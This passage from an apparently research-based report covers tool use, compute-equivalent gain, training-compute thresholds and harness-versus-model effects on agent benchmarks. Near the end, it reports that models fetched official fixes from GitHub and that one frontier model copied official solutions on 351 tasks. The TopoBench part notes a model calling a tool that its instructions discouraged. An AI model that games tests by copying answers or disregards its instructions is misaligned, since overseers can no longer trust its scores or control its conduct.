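| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% |

Four of the seven models did worse with tools, though two of them lost only about a point or less. With tools, the models also had to find information that they were otherwise given. Many runs crashed, including 39% of Kimi K2.5's. The structured instructions cut Kimi's crash rate to 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 9% to 2%. That was enough for Gemini to recover its lost points, but Kimi recovered only about a quarter of its loss.

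*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tool design can matter. It tested DeepSeek V3.2 on fifty hard Bridges puzzles, in which the player connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The model could call tools that kept track of the board, but it couldn't run its own code. If it could, it might well have written a program to solve the puzzles. With no tools, it solved 40%. With one tool for making moves and another that summarized the board as data, such as how many bridges each island still needed, it solved 46%. Adding a third tool that drew the board as a text grid lowered the score to 42%. With a fuller set of data tools, the model solved 50%, whether or not it also had the drawing tool.

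These differences are small, because each puzzle is worth two points. The share of answers with a valid board rose more clearly, from 50% to 100%, once a tool tracked the moves. Maniparambil and colleagues think the drawing hindered the model because it reasons about these puzzles as a set of equations and has to convert each picture into that form. The model still called the drawing tool about eight times per puzzle, even when its instructions discouraged this.

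### Which tools help

The most useful tools in these experiments ran something and returned a result that the model couldn't reliably work out for itself, such as a program's output, whether Lean accepted a proof, or a kernel's running time. Extra reading material helped much less. When Arnal and colleagues removed the textbook passages containing the human-written proofs, the number of tasks solved fell from 204 to 200 for Opus 5 and from 136 to 133 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and neither change was statistically significant. More checking tools don't necessarily help either. Adding two to the Verilog harness, which already had a compiler and a simulator, left Gemini 3.1 Pro's score almost unchanged.

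Even useful output can make a run fail if there is too much of it. After Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the compiler error in its random-number generator, it ran a simulation that printed a value for each of more than 6,000 cycles. The harness added all of these values to the model's input, which pushed it over the limit of about a million tokens and crashed the run. A harness that passed on only the first few lines, or only the failed checks, would have avoided the crash.

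The model also has to act on what it reads. In the basic Verilog harness, GLM-4.7 ran the simulator in 97% of its runs but solved fewer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which simulated its design in 27% of its successful runs and 8% of its failed ones. Yubeaton and colleagues suspect that GLM-4.7 kept running the tools without making good use of the results.

The same Verilog harness lowered Kimi K2.5's score by 12 points and raised Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 7, so a regulator cannot account for a tool by adding a fixed value to every model's score.

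## How much training compute is a tool worth?

The gains in the last two sections are in percentage points, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP. To compare the two, we need to know how much extra training compute would have improved a model as much as the tool did. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure of this, the compute-equivalent gain, and estimated it from other people's published results. They put the gain at more than 20 times the training compute for a model with a calculator and other simple tools, and more than 43 times for one that could look up similar text. Both figures apply only to particular tests, and the models are now several years old.

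### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an addition such as a tool. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the tool.
2. Measure the performance $p^{*}$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the tool.
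3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model would need to reach $p^{*}$ without the tool.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP scores 40% on a test without a search engine and 55% with one. If a larger model of the same kind needs $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to score 55% without search, the gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, dividing the compute between parameters and data to get the best performance.

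Step 3 is the hard one because it may require a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually settled for a lower bound. They looked for a large model that did worse without the tool than a small model did with it. The gain is then at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's.

Where they couldn't find such a pair, they sometimes extrapolated. For example, a technique for checking mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 points, while training with 200 times more compute raised it by 20. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the technique is worth $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times as much training compute.

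### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words much easier to predict. For example, if a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator call just before "29%" helps GPT-J predict that number. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in, and called the resulting model Toolformer.

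They compared it with two much larger models that had no tools, Meta's OPT-66B and OpenAI's GPT-3. They also tested Toolformer with its tool calls blocked. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | OPT-66B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (filling in a missing fact) | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| ASDiv (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
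| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, questions in German | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

GPT-J took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and GPT-3 about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, roughly 20 times as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on facts, maths and dates, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tasks at more than 20 times. On question answering, Toolformer did worse than GPT-3 but beat OPT-66B, which took about 7 times as much compute to train as GPT-J, so they put that gain at more than 7 times. They found no significant gain from the translator.

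Some results in the table cast doubt on the figure of 20. On the date questions, GPT-J beat GPT-3 without any tools, so the lower-bound method would give a factor of 20 for having no tool at all. On the maths problems, Toolformer with its tools off narrowly beat GPT-3. Some of this is due to fine-tuning, but GPT-J also beat OPT-66B there before any fine-tuning. These models differ in more than their training compute, and on some tests the extra compute does not seem to have improved scores.

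Turning on the calculator and the calendar raised the maths score from 14.8% to 40.4% and the date score from 5.9% to 27.3%, but the conversion of these gains into compute is doubtful.

Another problem with the result on missing facts is that it overstates the saving in training compute. In 98% of those cases, Toolformer called a question-answering system that is itself a language model with its own document search. The $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP doesn't include the compute that others used to train this second model.

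Tools also did little for very small models. Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Apart from the Wikipedia search, which was easy to use, the other tools began to help only at around 775 million parameters.

### WebGPT and memory retrieval

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model wrote commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then composed an answer from the quotes. To teach GPT-3 the commands, the researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions.

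Davidson and colleagues give WebGPT a gain equivalent to more than 13 times the training compute. This figure comes from comparing two ways to improve a model that already browses, so it doesn't measure the gain from adding a browser. Training the model on eight times as many human recordings helped more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained both sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so 13 times the parameters means 13 times the compute.

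The trends that Nakano and colleagues report fit this. They scored answers with a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Each doubling of the recordings added about 0.13 to the score, and each doubling of the parameters added about 0.09, though the second trend was noisier. At those rates, eight times the recordings (three doublings) adds 0.39, and going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters (3.75 doublings) adds 0.34. If one model's score is 0.39 higher, people would prefer its answers about 60% of the time. A 13-fold increase in compute can therefore bring a fairly modest improvement in practice.

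TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, offers a more direct comparison. A WebGPT model with 760 million parameters gave truthful answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did without a browser, which implies a gain of more than 220. However, this WebGPT model also wrote four answers to each question and submitted the one that a second model rated highest, so the gain isn't all due to the browser. The share of GPT-3's answers that were both truthful and informative didn't rise with model size. If more training doesn't improve the score, $C'$ may not exist, and 220 is just the ratio between the model sizes that OpenAI happened to test.

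The third case is memory retrieval. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens and looks up similar chunks in a database of nearly two trillion tokens. Extra layers process those chunks and the text that followed them in the original documents. For models with 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval helped about as much as using ten times as many parameters.

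They also added retrieval to models that they had already trained without it, which is closer to adding a tool. Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from these models:

- On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval predicted the text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it. That is a gain of more than 43.
- On C4, a collection of web pages, they got gains of 8 and 17 for two different model sizes.
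- On two other datasets, retrieval made almost no difference.

The figure of 43 is again the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the comparison, so the true gain on Wikitext103 could be higher. Some of the measured gain could also come from leaked test text, which a retrieval model can read from its database. Borgeaud and colleagues removed the Wikitext103 test articles and near-copies of test documents to limit this. They still found that some of the improvement came from copying retrieved text, and some from using its information more generally.

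### What it costs to add a tool

All three additions cost very little compared with the original training. The table gives the estimates by Davidson and colleagues and converts their percentages to dollars for the 70-billion-parameter example model, using the same price that put its full training run at 4.4 million dollars.

| Addition | Share of original training compute | Same share for the example model | Approximate cost |
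|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 0.1% | $6.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | $4,400 |
| WebGPT | 0.01% | $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | $440 |
| Memory retrieval | under 3.3% | under $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | under $145,000 |

Even if a law counted this extra training, memory retrieval would raise the example's total from 6.3 to about $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, still well below the European threshold.

The estimates leave out human labour, which was probably the main expense for WebGPT. They also leave out the compute that Toolformer's developers used to generate and filter tool calls. Filtering left only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

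On the other hand, the percentages may be too high for a larger model. Fine-tuning compute depends on the number of parameters and fine-tuning tokens, and a bigger model doesn't necessarily need more tokens to learn the same tools. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 260 million tokens. Training the example model on that many would take $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than 0.002% of its original training compute, and cost under 100 dollars. Today a downstream developer may not have to pay even that, because many models can already call tools when they are released.

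Davidson and colleagues list no extra inference compute for WebGPT, which is right for their comparison because both models in it browse. But WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions before answering a question, so it could use more inference compute than a model that answers without browsing.

### Converting the example model

If the example model got a gain of 20 from its tools on some task, its performance there would match that of a model trained with

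$$20 \times 6.3 \times 10^{24} = 1.26 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is above both the European and the American thresholds. With a gain of 7, the result would be $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American one. On a task where the tools don't help, the result would be $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, below both. The same system would fall into three legal categories, depending on the test.

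This does not make it equivalent to a $10^{26}$ model in general. More training compute tends to improve performance on many tasks, whereas a calculator helps only on tasks where arithmetic is the obstacle. A model trained with 20 times the compute would probably also know more facts, write better code and follow harder arguments. Toolformer had no such general advantage. With its tools off, it predicted ordinary text exactly as well as a copy of GPT-J that Schick and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar text without tool calls. A developer could also give the same calculator to the model trained with more compute.

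A gain of 20 is also unlikely to carry over to the example model, because its training compute is about 420 times GPT-J's. A current model of that size can probably solve most simple word problems unaided, so a calculator would add little. The gain could be far larger on other tasks. In the experiment with long chains of switches, a 30-billion-parameter model that could run code solved problems that frontier models almost always failed when they couldn't run code.

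Finally, the definition assumes compute-optimal training, but the example model wasn't trained that way. A rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use implies that a developer with $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP should train a model of about 210 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens. The example model is a third of that size and was trained on three times as much text, so it takes less compute to run but is somewhat less capable than it could be. Multiplying its actual compute by 20 therefore gives a figure that is a little too high.

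### Problems with the measure

Davidson and colleagues chose their figures in a way that pushes these lower bounds upward. When several pairs of models gave different gains on a test, they usually kept the highest. They also point out that researchers tend to publish the tests and comparisons that make their own technique look good.

Extrapolated figures can be much less reliable. For Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific papers, a fitted curve implied that this training and voting among many answers together improved results on one maths test as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of their extrapolated estimates implausibly high.

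The estimated gain also depends heavily on the baseline. For Toolformer's question answering, comparison with OPT-66B gives a gain above 7. If we draw a line through the scores of GPT-J and GPT-3, assuming that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is about 2 on TriviaQA, 4.5 on Natural Questions and 9.5 on a third test, Web Questions. Two models are far too few for a reliable line, but the figure of 7 has a weakness too, because it compares models from different families.

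Davidson and colleagues found the same sensitivity for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They estimated gains of 9 or more on several tests with Google's PaLM models, but between 1.2 and 2 with a set of Anthropic models, mostly on other kinds of test. In one case the calculation made no sense, because the larger model without the prompting had scored worse than the smaller one. It gave an estimate of 0.05, which would mean that the prompting was harmful.

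Gains from several additions can't simply be multiplied. The product of 20, 13 and 43 is more than 11,000, which would make the example equivalent to a model trained with $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several additions help with the same task, but they had too little data to check. In the estimates for Minerva, the effect of adding voting varied widely between tests. It raised the gain from 5 to only 6 on an easier maths test, but from 67 to 2,400 on a harder one.

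Tools can also be worth more together than separately. A model asked which team a footballer plays for now might need to get today's date from a calendar and then use it in a search. Toolformer couldn't do this, because its developers allowed only one tool call per question.

No amount of training can replace a tool for some tasks, such as looking up recent events or sending an email, so the measure has no meaning for them.

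Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. They place more weight on the overall pattern, in which most of the additions they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. On that basis, they propose a safety margin in decisions about releasing models. But most of those additions are prompting methods, ways of choosing between answers, or better training data, and only three are tools.

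### Evidence since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for web search or a coding environment on a current model. The nearest recent figures are for other things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reports a gain of 10 on some science and maths tests in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. That gain is for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Eli and Joel use the measure to predict later improvements in *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but they say their work contains a lot of guesswork.

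MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models' estimated training compute with their scores on a common capability scale, an index of several tests. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, developers would make up a twentyfold difference in compute in 9 to 13 months. An older estimate, which covers only the main training run, puts the factor at about 3 a year, so making up the same difference would take almost three years. Neither estimate separates the effect of tools from that of other improvements.

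In what is probably the most relevant experiment, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to do without a harness what a "teacher" model did with one. Students the same size as the teacher always did worse, but the gap narrowed or closed with larger students, longer written reasoning or simpler harnesses. This comes close to step 3 of the definition, since it concerns how much bigger a model must be to manage without the addition, but the results are not in training compute. The paper also proves, under an unproven assumption in complexity theory, that a harness running a search procedure can solve problems that a whole class of models that reason only briefly cannot. For such problems, $C'$ may not exist unless the model can also reason for longer.

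A tool's value can also change during a model's training. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images with tools and repeatedly tested it with and without them. The difference in accuracy peaked at 6.4 percentage points and then fell to 3.6, although overall performance kept rising for a while. The paper suggests that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. If that also happens with search and code, a gain measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

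Comparing a model's scores with and without tools can hide the answers that tools spoil. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separately counts the questions a model gets right only when tools are available and those it gets wrong only when they are available. It also checks whether the model actually called a tool. If tools fix ten answers and spoil eight, the score rises by only two, and a better harness might keep the ten and avoid some of the eight. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that changing only the harness shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 points, but it too reports accuracy and cost, not compute.

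Developers' own scores can't show how much training compute a tool is worth. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro with tools roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 without them, but the models come from different families, and converting the tools' benefit into training compute would require reliable compute figures for both. Davidson and colleagues proposed controlled experiments in which researchers would train models from one family compute-optimally, then test them with and without the same additions on tests chosen in advance. For agents that do things a bare model can't attempt, they suggested comparing one harness with another.

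## How much of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model?

An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, with the model choosing each tool call. Many researchers have kept a model fixed, changed the software around it (the harness) and compared the scores. In most of these experiments, swapping one full-featured harness for another changed the score by less than 10 points, and swapping the model changed it more. A few harness swaps changed the score by more than 30 points, in one case because the weaker harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

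### Splitting a score into parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the scores of medical agents into a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two, and noise. Their method requires running every model in every harness several times. Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses, in which each pair takes the same test twice:

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Model's average |
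|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 68, 72 | 72, 76 | 72 |
| Weak model | 38, 42 | 54, 58 | 48 |
| Harness's average | 55 | 65 | 60 |

1. The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average. It is +12 for the strong model and −12 for the weak one.
2. The harness effect is the harness's average minus the overall average, so +5 for the elaborate harness and −5 for the plain one.
3. The interaction is whatever these two effects leave unexplained in a pair's average. The weak model in the elaborate harness should score 60 − 12 + 5 = 53. It averages 56, so the interaction is +3.
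4. The noise is the distance between a single run and its pair's average, which is always 2 points here.

In symbols, the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ is

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and the other terms are the four parts in the same order. The interaction matters because the elaborate harness adds 16 points to the weak model and only 4 to the strong one. Its average gain, 10 points, is wrong for both.

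To express the parts as shares, researchers square each one and add up the squares over all eight runs. The model gets $8 \times 12^2 = 1{,}152$, the harness 200, the interaction 72 and the noise 32, or 79%, 14%, 5% and 2% of the total. Squaring exaggerates the differences. The gap between the models is 2.4 times the gap between the harnesses (24 points versus 10), but the model's share is almost six times the harness's.

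The shares also depend on which models the researchers picked. Suppose the weak model had scored 20 points higher in every run. The elaborate harness would still add 16 points to the weak model's score and 4 to the strong model's, but the model's share would fall from 79% to 10% and the harness's would rise from 14% to 60%. The models' ranking would also depend on the harness, because the weak model would lose by 10 points in the plain harness and win by 2 in the elaborate one.

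Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters in five harnesses, three times each. The 107 tasks included calculating risk scores, searching long patient histories and resolving insurance denials in a browser. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in performance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12% and noise for 18%.

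These shares varied by task. When the agent had to find a fact in a patient history too long for the model's input, the harness accounted for 25% and the interaction for about 15%. On workflows with many documents, which the agents rarely completed, noise accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

The harness often mainly affected whether the agent answered at all. On the calculations and patient histories, the share of tasks a model answered differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions it answered in all five harnesses, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

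### Large gaps between harnesses

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in December 2025 that switching the harness changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

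The leaderboard introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows larger gaps. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it compares SWE-Agent, a harness for editing code repositories, with a general-purpose harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both gaps are 34 points, or 17 of the 50 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn that a harness can fail without a visible error and make a model look worse than it is. They fixed the faults they found, but others may remain.

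Zhang and colleagues argue that among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, six frontier models scored within 4.9 points of one another in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. These results resemble the second version of the invented table, where the models were close together and the harness accounted for most of the variation.

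The most striking gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score on the same games was 62.7% in one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% in another. Those two runs used different settings for how long the model reasons, but at equal settings the gap still ranged from 36 to about 80 points. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, and the other about $26,000.

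ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately minimal. A model running in it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness, the software that runs the model during the test, may have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the low score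 to the harness, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra support this explanation.

The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the newer model accounted for 55 points of the gap and the better harness for the other 37.

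### Evidence that the model matters more

The broadest comparison is *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, using Harbor, software that runs many agent tests in a common format. Each model ran in its developer's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's, Gemini CLI for Google's) and in Terminus-2, which works with any model. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models, about five times the 9-point gap between the best and worst harnesses.

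That ratio partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between models would have been smaller if only the three strongest had been tested.

Shi and colleagues also studied why agents fail. Two people labelled 200 failed runs by three frontier models on hard tasks, and a model then labelled 6,028. In both kinds of harness, the most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that broke hidden tests. A better harness may not help much if the model misunderstands the problem. The labels are rough, because the model's labels agreed only moderately with the people's.

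METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had a practical reason to study the question. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple harnesses made models look worse than they were. In February 2026 it therefore compared them with the commercial ones:

- Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop of acting and reading the result. METR resampled its results many times, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what a coin toss would give.
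- GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out the best. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples. That hints at an advantage for Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million to check whether it had run out of tokens, and the result barely changed. METR also notes that people normally correct Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its tests run without a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering more help, even though no user was present.

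*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences between harnesses. They repaired SWE-bench Pro and ran three open-weight models on its 642 remaining tasks in three harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in results and the harness for 0.3%.

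Both of those shares are much smaller than the 58% and 12% in the medical study because Dan and colleagues divided up the variation in results on individual tasks. Each result is a pass or a fail, and most of the variation comes from the task's difficulty and from luck. Wang, Zhao and Ding averaged over tasks first, which cancels most of the luck and removes the differences in difficulty. The ratio of the model's share to the harness's share is easier to compare, and it is about 9 in Dan and colleagues' study and 5 in the medical study.

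### Harness swaps and identical reruns

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effect of changing the harness, the software around the model. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs commands, and repeated many of the runs.

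On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness (the software around the model) changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, the same share as an identical rerun. Swapping the model changed 26%. Pass rates changed less, because some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

A larger set of 445 easier tasks allowed more precise comparisons. In eight of twelve comparisons, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between two harnesses running the same model. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every step.

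There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the easier ones.

These results suggest caution about small studies. With 45 tasks, a test would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. In a 2026 conference paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, of which only the largest was clearly different from zero.

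Costs varied far more. Vats and Golev found that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. The harness with the shortest instructions wasn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step added to the history the model had to reread.

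A harness that scores no higher than another can still solve more tasks for the same money. If one harness uses 25,000 tokens per solved task and another uses a million, a million tokens is enough to solve 40 tasks with the first but only one with the second.

### Weaker models and particular pairings

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. For nine models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

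Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (the correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). Yao and colleagues ran each model and harness combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. Even if all seven harnesses were equally good, chance would produce a gap between the highest and lowest scores. Strong models were still sensitive to the harness on a stricter measure. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full varied by 9 points between harnesses, while its average score, which gives partial credit, varied by less than 7.

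Published scores on SWE-bench Verified fit the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists several models in both mini-SWE-agent and their developers' own harnesses:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

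The scores come from different testers, so this is only suggestive. A model that solves most of the tasks also has less room to improve.

On very hard tasks, the pattern reversed. Shi and colleagues selected 82 tasks that frontier models usually failed and ran nine models on them. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their developers' harnesses. The other six models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in either harness, and three of them did slightly better in Terminus-2. A better harness makes little difference when a model can solve almost none of the tasks. The alternative to Terminus-2 for these six was also Claude Code, which Anthropic optimised for its own models.

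Training can make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. Even without such training, a harness that suits a model for one kind of work may not suit it for another. OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B on the everyday tasks in *Harness-Bench*, but the worst of three for the same model on Liu and Han's set of 445 software problems.

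### Why the results differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. On the patient histories in the medical study, the average variance in scores from changing the harness was 64% of that from changing the model. When Wang, Zhao and Ding included only three of their five models, the figure rose to 145%. So Zhang and colleagues can be right that the harness often matters more than the model among similar frontier models, and Shi and colleagues can also be right that it matters less across models of very different strength.

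What the weaker harness lacks probably matters more. Mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, but a capable model can use it to read files, edit them and run tests, so Claude Code's extra tools add little on software problems. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discards the model's reasoning, which the model can't easily replace in a long game whose rules it has to discover.

Wang, Zhao and Ding tested this with their own small harness, whose features they could switch off one at a time. One feature condenses the history when it approaches the input limit. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs. On medical calculations, which are much shorter, switching the feature off made no real difference.

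The models' input was limited to about 65,000 tokens so that condensing would matter. In the five full harnesses, where the models could use their normal input limits, condensing happened in only 2% to 5% of runs. Condensing can therefore be essential or unused, depending on how long the task is and how much input the model can take.

Time limits have a similar effect. On the 82 hard tasks, agents ran out of time in 42% of runs with Terminus-2 and 26% of runs with the other harnesses, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap between them. METR's fourfold increase in tokens made no difference, presumably because the original token limit was already high enough.

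A poor connection between the harness and the test can also produce a large gap in scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference is weak evidence of how well the harness would work for a firm that had set it up properly.

### Tools that both harnesses share

Tools can add a lot to performance even when switching harnesses has little effect. In the software tests by Liu and Han and by Dan and colleagues, every harness let the model run commands. If a coding environment adds 40 points and both harnesses include one, switching between them can leave the score unchanged. In the experiments described earlier, taking tools away reduced performance far more than switching harnesses did.

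The software tests also exclude web search almost entirely. Liu and Han cut off internet access after finding that 71% of early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Dan and colleagues did the same after a frontier model copied official solutions on 351 tasks. Cutting off access makes the tests fairer, but they no longer measure how much search helps a programmer who needs current documentation.

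However, some harness effects don't come from tools. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, the better harness improved the model's memory but didn't give it a search engine or a coding environment. On the 82 hard tasks, tool effects are mixed with other harness effects, because Terminus-2 runs the loop differently from the other harnesses and also lacks their web and image tools.

The model effect includes skill with tools. A model that calls tools well and recovers from errors scores higher in every harness, so this advantage is counted as part of the model effect even though it would disappear without tools. The 58% in the medical study is therefore the model's share of the differences between complete agents. It doesn't measure how much performance would remain without tools.

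The invented table would need another column to separate the effect of the tools from that of the rest of the harness. It would show each model's score with the same harness but no tools. None of these studies reports that score.

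## Do tools bring dangerous capabilities within reach?

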